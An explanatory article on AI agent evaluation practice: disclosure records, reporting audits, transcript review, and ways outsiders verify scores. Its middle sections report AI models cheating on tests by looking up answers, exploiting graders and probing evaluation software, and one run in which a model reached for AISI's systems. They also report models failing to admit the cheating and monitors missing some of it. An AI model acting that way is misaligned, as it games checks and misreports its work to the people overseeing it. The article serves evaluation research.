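Moghadasi and Ghaderi's "manifest" is a template for recording a single agent run. It covers the benchmark, harness, model settings, cost and failures, but has no field for reasoning effort or memory, both of which can change a score considerably. The example below, for an invented model (Larch 3) and an invented benchmark (RepairSet), adds those two fields, along with items from the Network and the Canadian institute.

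| Field | Entry | Question a reader can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure Larch 3 in a general-purpose harness | Is this typical use, or the best the model can do? |
| Evaluator | Independent company; the developer gave free access to the model | Who might gain from a high score? |
| Benchmark | RepairSet 2.1, all 120 tasks, with code version | Did the evaluator leave out any tasks? |
| Model | Larch 3, dated version, from the developer's own service; safety filters on | Which model answered, and could a filter have stopped it? |
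| Run dates | November 9–11, 2026 | Could the service have changed since? |
| Harness | Runner 1.4, with code version and full system prompt | Can I run the same software? |
| Tools | Command line and file editor; no internet | Could the model have looked up the answers? |
| Environment | Container fingerprint; 4 processors; 8 GB of memory, strictly enforced | Would my machine give the agent the same resources? |
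| Model settings | High reasoning effort; temperature 1.0; no random seed available | How much reasoning and chance went into the answers? |
| Limits per attempt | 150 steps, 2 hours, 200,000 output tokens | Could a larger budget raise the score? |
| Tuning | Six prompts tried on 25 separate practice tasks; all results attached | Is this the luckiest of several scores? |
| Attempts | Three independent attempts per task, averaged | What should I expect from one attempt? |
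| Grader | Test suite 2.1.0; crashes count as failures | Would someone else mark the work the same way? |
| Score | 222 of 360 attempts, or 61.7%; 95% interval 54% to 69% | How large a lead could be chance? |
| Successes per task | Three: 58 tasks; two: 18; one: 12; none: 32 | Does the model solve the same tasks every time? |
| Failures | Wrong result 71; time limit 29; tool error 14; endless loop 12; crash 9; refusal 3 | Why did the model fail? |
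| Cost | 412 million input tokens at $2 per million; 31 million output tokens at $10 per million; $1,134 in total | Can I afford to use it, or to repeat the test? |
| Withheld | Transcripts for 100 of the 120 tasks, to limit contamination | What can I not check? |

A container's fingerprint, or digest, is a long code calculated from its contents, so any change to the contents produces a different digest. Evaluators usually identify a container by a name and a tag such as "latest", but its owner can later attach the same tag to a different container. Similarly, a provider can connect a general model name to a newer model without announcing it, which is why Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the date of the run.

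With the full record, a reader can calculate several figures besides the headline score. At least one of the three attempts succeeded on 88 of the 120 tasks, so pass@3 is 73.3%. The model solved 58 tasks, or 48.3%, on all three attempts, which is the relevant figure for someone who needs it to succeed every time. A reader who thinks crashes should not count against the model can exclude the nine attempts that crashed and get a score of 63.2%. Giving the 29 attempts that ran out of time longer to finish could have raised the score to at most 69.7%. The run cost about $5.11 per successful attempt, including the cost of the failures.

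A reader can also use the successes per task to check the interval. Treating all 360 attempts as independent would give a range of 57% to 67%, which is too narrow because three attempts at an easy task tend to succeed together. Averaging each task's attempts and then measuring how much the 120 averages vary gives the wider range of 54% to 69%. Another NIST publication, NIST AI 800-3, describes a more elaborate statistical method and reports, using data from 22 models on three benchmarks, that it often measures the uncertainty more precisely.

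### Records that software can read

Nobody can compare thousands of records like this by hand. Every Eval Ever is a shared format for such records, with a public collection of results. Converters rewrite the logs of widely used evaluation software, including AISI's Inspect, with the same field names. A record in this format includes the score, metric, sampling settings and prompt template, and it identifies the evaluator as the model's developer, a third party or a collaboration of the two. It can also hold results for individual tasks.

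Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public website using this collection. Their software adds basic facts about the models, such as release dates, and descriptions of the benchmarks, which a language model compiles from papers and online catalogues. It then has to match related records, because the same model may appear as "gpt-4" in one source and "OpenAI GPT-4" in another.

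Next, the software assigns each score a precise place within its benchmark. "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is ambiguous because several tests use that name. The full path for this score goes from the MATH family to a collection of tests by Artificial Analysis, then to the 500-question version of MATH, its advanced section, and finally accuracy as the metric. Two "MATH" scores can then appear side by side only if they measure the same thing.

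Finally, the software checks every result for four things:

- **Reproducibility:** are the basic settings for a rerun there? All results need a temperature and an output limit. Agent results also need the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.
- **Completeness:** how much of a 28-field description has the benchmark got?
- **Provenance:** who reported the score?
- **Comparability:** do scores from different setups or organisations differ by more than 5%, and which settings differ?

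The website lists the missing fields by name for researchers and describes them in a plain sentence for other readers, for example that nobody documented how the model was prompted. It does not assign grades.

The first check is lenient. A multiple-choice result can pass by reporting only a temperature and an output limit, yet the large swings Parupudi measured all occurred at a single temperature. The comparability check ignores sampling error, so a 5% difference on a small benchmark may be due to chance.

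### How often do evaluators disclose the settings?

Almost every result that Reuel and colleagues collected failed even the lenient check. Their collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. They combined results for the same model, benchmark and metric into 50,461 groups, 96.5% of which lacked at least one basic setting. Temperature was missing from 93.9% of the groups and the output limit from 95.6%. No agent result had an evaluation plan or a statement of limits. The median benchmark's own documentation contained only 10.7% of the description that the researchers looked for.

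The same study has the most direct evidence on developers' own releases. It compares records for 180 combinations of model and benchmark where both the developer and an outsider had reported results. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained 0.0%. The comparison is useful because it holds the model and the benchmark constant, but a rate of exactly zero calls for some caution. The collection draws partly on copied leaderboards and contributions from volunteers. If a developer gives its temperature in a footnote to a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, and the person who enters the score leaves it out, the setting counts as missing. The figure therefore shows how little usable information reaches a shared database, and developers may disclose somewhat more in their own documents.

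Other evidence supports this, including the unexplained gap between Epoch AI's and Anthropic's GPQA Diamond scores. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) also cites figures in which the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 over its last two releases, though the index rates developers' openness about many subjects besides evaluation.

STREAM is a more specific standard for chemical and biological tests. It gives developers a template for reporting them and helps outsiders judge whether a model report contains enough detail to assess the tests. Reuel and colleagues class STREAM as a partial reporting framework in their comparison of 15 earlier formats and tools. It has no format for data from individual runs, so it would complement something like Every Eval Ever rather than replace it.

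Researchers have examined academic papers more closely. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a large publication database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that tested named language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They obtained readable full text for 4,766 and used a language model to record which settings each paper reported. Some settings don't apply to every model, since some models have no reasoning mode, for example. The researchers could establish which settings applied for 3,052 of the papers.

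Only 36 of the 3,052 papers, or 1.18%, disclosed every setting that applied. Even if the language model overlooked as many complete papers as it found, the rate would be below 3%. The rates for single settings varied a great deal:

| What the paper disclosed | Share of papers to which it applied |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
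| Tool use | 5.6% |

The settings used to calculate the 1.18% did not include the date. Complete disclosure rose from 0.60% of papers in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026. None of the 705 education papers or 84 law papers disclosed all the settings.

An all-or-nothing measure is harsh because it counts a paper that omits one setting the same as a paper that omits all of them. Readers can also guess some omitted settings easily. If a paper never mentions tools, the evaluation probably used none. Omitting the reasoning mode is harder to excuse, since a model may run with or without reasoning and the choice can affect the score.

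The missing dates made it harder for Gringras and Salahshoor to measure in their audit how far each tested model was behind the best model available at the time of the test. Where a paper gave no date, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, which put the median gap at 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capability index. Assuming no delay raises the gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year's delay lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 usable papers that did state a date, the median gap was 3.52. Those papers may differ from the rest in other ways, but the existence of a gap is much more certain than its size.

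For agent tests, Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four for older question-and-answer or coding tests. They gave each of the five parts of their template 0, 0.5 or 1, using the paper and its public code. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older type 0.66:

| Part of the record | Agent benchmarks (8) | Classical benchmarks (4) |
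|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | does not apply |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Reasons for failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| **Average** | **0.38** | **0.66** |

None of the eight agent papers gave a container digest or a usable figure for the cost of running the models. Cost and benchmark version explain most of the difference between the agent papers' average and that of the other papers. The researchers suggest that the harness part, which only agent papers have to fill in, lowers the agent average, but by their own table, leaving that part out would reduce the average slightly, to 0.36.

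This is a small pilot, and some scores are debatable. One person scored each paper once, and two of the agent papers had to be scored from their abstracts and code pages. MBPP, a classical coding benchmark, got full marks on cost for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench reported training time and got zero because it gave no cost for running the models. Applying the same rule to MBPP would lower the classical average to about 0.59, which still leaves a clear gap. SWE-bench also got zero on its harness, although it tested models directly, without an agent harness.

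Both audits cover academic papers, so neither measures how well developers document the scores in their own releases. The main purpose of a benchmark paper is to introduce a test, so a later paper that reports a new agent's score on SWE-bench might well describe its harness in more detail.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements in the twelve papers. They conclude that the best remedy is for the harness to write the record itself, and they supply about 30 lines of code for each of two open-source harnesses to do this at the end of a run. This would fill in most of the technical fields with almost no extra work, but it would not capture conflicts of interest or prompts that an evaluator tried in earlier runs and chose not to mention.

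## What do transcripts reveal that the score hides?

A harness can fill in most of a disclosure record automatically, but somebody has to examine the transcript to find out whether a failed task was solvable, or whether a model that passed a task did the work its designers intended. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass rate alone cannot support the conclusions people usually draw from it.

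### How to review thousands of transcripts

A full transcript includes the instructions and tools the agent received, each step of its work, any error messages, and the grading of its submission. Kirgis and colleagues want the grading record to include the material the grader received and the rules it applied, because graders are often erratic. The agent's instructions can also be hard to reconstruct, since the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider may each add their own.

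AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. Many transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. Staff first read a selection of failed attempts at ten tasks and noted anything that looked like a bug. They then used programs to count messages and tool calls in all the transcripts. Finally, they searched for telltale phrases and had another model label messages in some of the transcripts.

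The simple counts were very useful. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, an oddly regular length. The staff read these transcripts and found that 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that".

Counting won't find behaviour that leaves no such pattern. US CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three AI reviewers read each transcript. They are given the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Each reviewer reports what it found, a confidence score from 1 to 10, and which messages a person should check. US CAISI counted a case if the average confidence was at least 5. It found that reviewers were much more reliable when they had the intended solution,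 because without it they flagged legitimate but unusual solutions.

An obvious objection is that AI reviewers make mistakes too, so evaluators would need to evaluate the reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. They also provide a test of this. They checked by hand all 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated airline customer, and found 25 of them faulty. They then compared their list with those of two AI reviewers and an earlier team at Amazon:

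| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Also on the researchers' list of 25 | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Amazon's team | 24 | 20 | 4 |

The AI reviewers missed very little but raised many false alarms, so they are good for deciding what people should read but bad for producing a final count. The two human teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks, so the list of 25 is open to dispute.

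### Failures that are not the model's fault

Of the 25 faulty tasks, nine had an answer key that contradicted the airline's written policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a booking when the policy did not allow it. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Kirgis and colleagues found that 13 agents solved an average of 20.8% of tasks on all five attempts on the full benchmark, and 40.0% without the faulty tasks.

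This large change is mostly arithmetic. The two averages imply that agents solved only 1.6% of the faulty tasks every time, so removing those tasks halves the number of tasks but takes away almost no successes. The AI reviewers were also told to look for faults only in failed attempts, so they could find reasons to raise a score but none to lower it.

Faulty graders can produce wrong scores even when the tasks are sound. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers and understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

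Refusals are harder to interpret. The model that kept apologising in AISI's tests scored zero, just like a model that tried and failed. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether the model could solve tasks it had never attempted. Other models started work and then gave up. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that, for several agents, about 30% of messages on difficult tasks amounted to claims that the task was impossible with the information provided.

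AISI also found that two models from one developer hardly used their reasoning modes, even though it had set reasoning effort to high for every model that had one. A disclosure record would correctly have listed both runs as "high", and readers would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

A model may fail a task because it ran out of budget, not because it lacked the ability. AISI's attempts ended when the model found the flag, filled its context window (the text it can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. Kirgis and colleagues cite later research on simulated cyberattacks in which performance kept improving up to 50 million tokens, rising by about the same amount each time the budget was multiplied by a given factor. Those were different tasks, so we can't infer how many of AISI's failures a larger budget would have turned into successes, but the result is a good reason to report how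 many attempts hit the limit.

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), at Princeton University and elsewhere, ran nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They used AI to review 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks and found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. They also note that if a provider temporarily blocks an agent for sending too many requests, and the agent doesn't try again, the harness may simply record a wrong answer, which makes the block easy to overlook.

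Some of that 40% of failures might have happened even without the obstacles. On two of the benchmarks, agents broke an explicit instruction in their final answer in over 60% of failed tasks, and a single run can contain both an obstacle and a broken instruction. An agent that got past an obstacle might also have made another mistake later. To find out, the researchers would have had to save the state of each run at the point of failure, fix the fault and continue from there, which they did not have the resources to do.

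### Successes that are not what they seem

Transcripts can also show that a score is too high. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent that was supposed to research a question on the web found the benchmark's answers there instead. A worse problem was that a harness from τ-Bench's official code collection showed every model a file of worked examples that included tasks from the test. Nobody could have detected this leak from the scores. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with that harness when they found the leak, and they threw out all the results.

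US CAISI searched its past evaluations for cheating that had led to a passing score. The results NIST published show cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of security exercises. On SWE-bench Verified, agents looked up the solution in 0.1% of runs and exploited the grader in 0.2%. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws, 4.8% of runs passed because the agent crashed the target instead of using the specified flaw.

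These rates are low, but they are averages over many models. According to NIST, reviewers found four cases on Cybench, three from GPT-5 and one from o3, both OpenAI models. A low average rate can therefore still distort a comparison between two models.

AISI's July 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. It defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that the model takes to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit. The definition does not require intent to deceive. The tests were cybersecurity exercises that allowed models to break into a specified system but not to go beyond it. Nobody prompted the models to cheat.

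AISI ran five models 475 times each, and all five attempted to cheat, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. The detected cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs (about 37) to 14.1% (about 67). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the 14.1% figure for GPT-5.4. The methods included searching for answers online, attacking systems outside the exercise, and probing the evaluation software for the solution.

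An AI monitor read the reasoning and actions in every run. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. To estimate how much cheating it missed, AISI then tested it on examples that people had identified. Because the monitor still misses some cheating, AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds, which is reasonable as long as few false alarms remain. However, the test included only cheating that people had spotted, so the monitor could miss more than estimated if there is some cheating that both people and the monitor overlook.

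AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, so the rates do not mean that a tenth of its published successes are false. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports, but that it cannot guarantee this.

AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat, but it compared only five models, too few to be conclusive. By contrast, NIST cites an experiment with deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks, in which more capable models generally cheated more.

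AISI also tried two easier ways of detecting cheating. When it asked the models about their behaviour, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable, since models often cheated without mentioning it. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. A monitor therefore needs to see the model's actions as well as what it wrote about them.

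A score can leave out what a model did while failing a task. In one run, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, so it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The model would have received the same score if it had simply given up.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

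If reviewers find cheating, the evaluator still has to decide how to score it. METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, faced this decision in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's headline measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which METR estimates a model succeeds half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model itself can keep working, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR estimates the 50% point from the model's success rates on more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

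GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its usual harness. METR (2026) published three estimates, which differ only in how it counted the cheating attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
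| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

Leaving out the disputed attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, the ones that matter most for placing the 50% point of a strong model. It may also bias the result in the model's favor, because if a model cheats mainly when it can't solve a task honestly, the excluded attempts are likely failures. Both of the higher estimates are far longer than any task in the set, so they depend on extrapolation.

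Some people would count the cheating as success, arguing that finding a shortcut shows real ability. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut may depend on a flaw that exists only in the test. This seems right for a measure of ordinary software work, although finding the flaw may be good evidence of a different skill. But a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without cheating, so counting these attempts as failures may make 11.3 hours too low as an estimate of ability. It is still a fair measure of what the model achieves within the rules.

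METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. Without a reliable measurement of its own, it had to base this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect the cheating rate. Some of US CAISI's own rules were unclear or too broad, and rewriting them also reduced false alarms from its reviewers.

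### Should evaluators publish transcripts?

The best argument for publishing transcripts is that outsiders can ask questions that did not occur to the evaluator. SWE-bench's public leaderboard stores the transcripts of submitted runs. US CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recounts that when users discovered agents could look up later versions of the code they were supposed to fix, they could check how far this had affected earlier results. US CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that those evaluators ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own runs allowed it. The benchmark's documentation had not clearly stated a preferred setting.

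Kapoor and colleagues published the transcripts of all their runs, which include 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. Epoch AI has published transcripts since February 2025, when *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) announced that readers could see the prompt, response and score for every question. In November 2026, Epoch still offered this for most of the benchmarks it runs itself, along with token counts and details of the scoring. Readers must first solve a CAPTCHA, which keeps out automated programs that might collect the questions for training data. The exceptions include most of FrontierMath, as well as MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems that Epoch withholds because of unresolved copyright questions. Epoch also said in 2025 that it would soon link each public result to the exact version of the code that produced it, but its website still describes this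 as a plan.

Epoch's precautions guard against contamination, the most common reason for withholding transcripts. A transcript contains the question and often a correct answer, so a model could learn both in training or find them during a test. NIST cites a study in which performance fell by about 15% when agents lost access to a website that hosted many benchmarks.

Hazardous content is a stronger reason to withhold transcripts than benchmark contamination. Evaluators can replace a contaminated benchmark, but a successful run on a cybersecurity task may contain a working attack, and they can't undo its publication. Transcripts can also contain trade secrets or personal data. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text of METR's post.

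Evaluators can publish a model's reasoning only if they have access to it. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, but AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of reasoning because it did not have full access to theirs. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 adjusts how much it reasons at each step, and its reasoning rarely mentioned the particular action that AISI classed as cheating. Missing reasoning makes it harder to understand why a model acted as it did, but it matters less for detecting cheating because the transcript still records the actions.

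US CAISI suggests that evaluators who cannot publish everything share transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, which keeps the rest of the test set private. Outsiders can then check the prompts, settings and grading, but they are likely to miss rare behaviour. If 0.3% of runs involve cheating, as on Cybench, a random sample of 100 transcripts has a 74% chance of containing no example. If 4.8% do, the chance is below 1%. Cheating also often depends on a flaw in a particular task, and the subset may not include that task.

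Encryption would let an evaluator release the full set of transcripts without exposing it to training programs. Once they received the key, anyone who had kept a copy could confirm that the evaluator had not altered the transcripts. Until then, they could not use the file to check the score, and a leaked key would permanently expose everything in it.

Summary statistics are the safest option for dangerous material. AISI published its findings from the 6,390 transcripts as rates and charts, with short redacted quotations and without naming the models. Other evaluators can learn what to look for, but they cannot challenge how AISI classified any particular run. They might want to, given that the two human teams disagreed over τ-Bench. A summary is more useful if it shows how the result depends on disputed judgements, as METR's three estimates do. Even good summaries cannot replace the originals.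 *Transect* (2026), AISI's new open-source tool for following long agent runs, produces readable reports, but regenerating a report with excerpts requires the source transcripts.

For sensitive tests, giving vetted researchers access to the transcripts seems to be the best of these options, because they can search for rare events and dispute individual verdicts without making the material public. Kirgis and colleagues recommend this, along with removing identifying details. Everyone else then has to trust the researchers and the terms they work under. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, which it understood to be a check for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight.

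## How can an outsider verify a published result?

A developer can publish a score without releasing any transcripts, so outsiders often need another way to check it. The available methods check different things, and all of them require trusting someone. Outsiders can rerun the benchmark, or the benchmark's owner can test the model on questions kept secret from the developer. Some leaderboards require the code behind each entry, some platforms run the test on their own computers, and special hardware can certify which model produced which score.

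### Running the benchmark again

The simplest check is to buy access to the model through its public interface and run the benchmark. This requires no help from the developer.

Epoch AI runs most models several times on each benchmark it administers, including 16 times on GPQA Diamond. It uses the provider's default temperature and leaves the system prompt empty for every model. The error bars on its main chart extend one standard error either way, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. Epoch's website also includes results from other organisations' leaderboards, which Epoch relies on the leaderboards' owners to check, so a score on the site is not always an independent result.

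Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations in version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index and runs each of them between one and five times. Five of the nine have private test sets, which carry 60% of the index's weight. Private questions make contamination less likely, but they leave only the other 40% of the index for another outsider to repeat.

Vals AI, a testing company that runs all its own evaluations, publishes costs alongside scores. In early October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the main index in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* with 68.90%, at $15.68 per test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.97% at $32.14. A company can afford these costs, but they add up quickly for an academic who wants to repeat several benchmarks on several models.

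An outsider can rerun the benchmark to measure how the commercially available model performs under their own settings. They have to trust the provider to serve the same model to everyone, and they may be unable to explain a score lower than the published one. Epoch, for example, could not explain the lower score it got for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it could solve over 25% of FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing for each answer. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that the next-best model had solved 2%. OpenAI released o3 to the public on April 16, 2025. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI, which had created FrontierMath, published its own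 test two days later. In that test, o3 scored about 10%.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch's possible explanations for the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal harness or more computing power. It might also have used different problems, since the November 2024 version of the benchmark had 180 problems and Epoch tested on 290 from a February 2025 version. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that it had tuned the released model for speed. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, so the 25% Chen had quoted was the top of a range OpenAI had published.

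If the newer set contains the older one, the change in problems cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 solutions. Even if o3 had failed all 110 added problems, 45 out of 290 would still be 15.5%. The harness, the computing budget or the model itself probably also made a difference, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

A similar gap had already appeared with a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool, while Epoch measured 11% with its own harness, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch said at the time that it lacked "full insight" into OpenAI's methods.

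OpenAI also had a stake in FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions and owned them. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the public learned about the funding only when OpenAI announced o3's record score, and that Epoch acknowledged it should have been more open.

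According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the FrontierMath material. A reader urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. Epoch was still building the holdout set when OpenAI announced its score, so nobody could yet use the set to check the score.

Epoch's rerun could not settle whether o3 had seen the questions in training, because contamination would have raised Epoch's score as well as OpenAI's. Comparing o3's score on the holdout questions with its score on the rest is a better test, but the holdout set has only 50 questions. A model that can solve a quarter of such problems could score anywhere from about 13% to 37% on 50 of them by chance, so the comparison would detect only severe contamination.

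Epoch's website now has a page on its funding that covers commissioned benchmark work. Readers can learn about a conflict of interest from this page, but they can't use it to check whether a score is right.

### Testing on hidden questions

ARC Prize tries to prevent this problem by keeping a held-out test set and running the models itself. ARC Prize Foundation's *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* introduced a badge for scores produced this way, which are the only ones ARC Prize recognises as verified. A developer can still test its model on the public tasks and publish the score, but without the badge.

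To test a closed model, ARC Prize has to send the hidden questions to the company that runs it, so they are not completely hidden. ARC Prize requires these companies to agree to keep none of the data, but it accepts that some questions may leak over time, so it calls the set "semi-private". It also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. ARC Prize has a separate, fully private set for its own competition, which very few people can access.

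ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing each model's scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a model that does just as well on the semi-private ones may have seen those too. This warning sign is useful but ambiguous, because the gap between the two scores also shrinks when models approach full marks on both sets.

Outsiders have to trust ARC Prize to run the test properly, since they cannot repeat it on the same tasks. Three academics review its methods and policy, but not each result. ARC Prize publishes its testing software, its settings, the model's outputs on public tasks, and replays of the ARC-AGI-3 games. It must publish a result within 30 days of a model's public release, or of finishing the test if the model is already out. Sponsors cannot extend this deadline, which makes it harder to hide a bad score.

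The method is expensive, and ARC Prize's policy limits spending to $10,000 per run. Yet every setting of GPT-6 Astra cost more than $17,000 on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize may have made an exception, or the totals may cover more than the hidden games. ARC Prize reports a single run rather than an average of several, so readers cannot tell how much of a score is due to chance.

Small developers may not be able to get their models tested at all. ARC Prize tests a commercial model only if its provider has revenue of more than $10 million a month. It reasons that a company with many paying customers is under pressure to build a model that does well on more than one benchmark. The rule also limits how many companies receive the hidden tasks.

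### Submitting the code with the score

Developers who do not qualify can enter ARC Prize's Community Leaderboard, where entries get only a light review. ARC Prize may check an exceptional open-source entry in full. The author must publish everything needed to run the solution, not just the model's weights (its trained parameters), and put it in a notebook on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions.

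ARC Prize's staff then read the code to check that it does not record the hidden tasks or send them to an unknown service. They open the notebook, replace the public tasks with semi-private ones, and start the run with one click. The run must finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000, of which ARC Prize may refund up to $2,500 for a new high score. If the entry needs manual repairs, ARC Prize may send it back.

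ARC Prize accepts the new score only if it is also close to the score on public tasks. The two may differ by up to 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, three for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The limits vary because the public tasks are easier than the hidden ones in ARC-AGI-1 and harder in ARC-AGI-3, although GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The author's own score does not count in the end, so this process tests the solution more than the author's claim.

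Transcripts like those on SWE-bench's leaderboard let anyone regrade an entry without paying for a new run, but they do not prove how they were produced. A dishonest entrant could alter them, or run the test ten times and submit only the best attempt. Publishing the code as well makes deception riskier, because others can run it and try to reproduce the score.

Code also has limited value for verification if it calls a closed model, because the reader can see the request but not the system behind the interface. Even an author who submits the complete harness may not know exactly which model answered.

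### Llama 4 on a chat leaderboard

A benchmark score can mislead when the tested model differs from the released one. In April 2025, Meta admitted to promoting Llama 4 scores from a different version than the one developers could get, according to GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025). Meta had entered that version in Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

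LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena also said it would update its policies to prevent such confusion. Even if all the votes were genuine, they were for the customised version, so a developer who chose Llama 4 because of its rank would not have got the model the voters liked.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) described a related problem on the same leaderboard. A leading developer tested 27 private variants there and then published the top scorer, according to the summary in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). The developer was Meta, which tested the variants in the months before it released Llama 4.

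If 27 variants are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance, the highest score will still be about two standard errors above their true level, on average. With a standard error of 10 rating points, luck adds about 20 points to the highest score. In practice some variants probably are better than others, so part of the gain from picking the best is real, but a reader who sees only the highest score can't tell how much.

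Because Meta released Llama 4's weights, outsiders could run the released version and compare it with the leaderboard entry. They could not do this with a closed model. Publishing the number of variants tested would help for both open and closed models, as would a rule that the entry must be the model customers will get.

### Running the test on a platform

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models and datasets. Its *Community Evals* (2026) describes a system, launched in February 2026, in which a benchmark can have its own leaderboard and each model's page lists its scores. The benchmark's owner specifies how to run the test in a file that follows the format of AISI's Inspect, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026).

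Anybody can submit a score for any model, and a badge tells readers where it came from. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists four:

| Badge | What it means |
|---|---|
| Verified | The evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own job service, using Inspect, and carries a valid token. |
| Community | Somebody proposed the result, and the model's owner has not yet merged it. |
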